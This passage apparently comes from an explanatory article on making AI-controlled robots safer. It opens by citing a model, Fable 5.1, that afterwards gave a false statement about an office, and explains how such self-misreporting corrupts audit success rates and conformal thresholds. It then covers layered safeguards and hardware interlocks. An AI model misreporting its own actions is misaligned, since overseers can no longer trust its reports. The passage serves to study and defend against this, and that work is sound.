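Fable 5.1 made the false statement about the office afterwards, so no rule for choosing the next step covers it. If the audit relies on the robot to report its own successes and mistakes, a false report makes the measured success rate wrong and, with online conformal prediction, also shifts the threshold. The evidence should instead come from cameras, door sensors or, in simulation, the simulator's record of where the robot went.

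Bhamidipaty and colleagues want more work on testing and safeguarding models that control robots. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) reports that Alexander Robey, George Pappas and other researchers recommend explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that shows when an action is safe. Pappas explains that a list of forbidden requests isn't enough, because the robot has to judge the same action by what is around it. For example, it is fine to pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

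Each of these measures helps only if some part of the system perceives the scene correctly. A rule against handing knives to children does nothing when the model hasn't noticed the child. Popular AI therefore recommends placing some limits below the model, including restrictions on motion, interlocks and emergency stops. In the knife scenario, a drawer that the robot can't open without an adult's code would work whether or not the model recognized the toddler. However, the robot also couldn't fetch a knife for an adult unless the adult entered the code.
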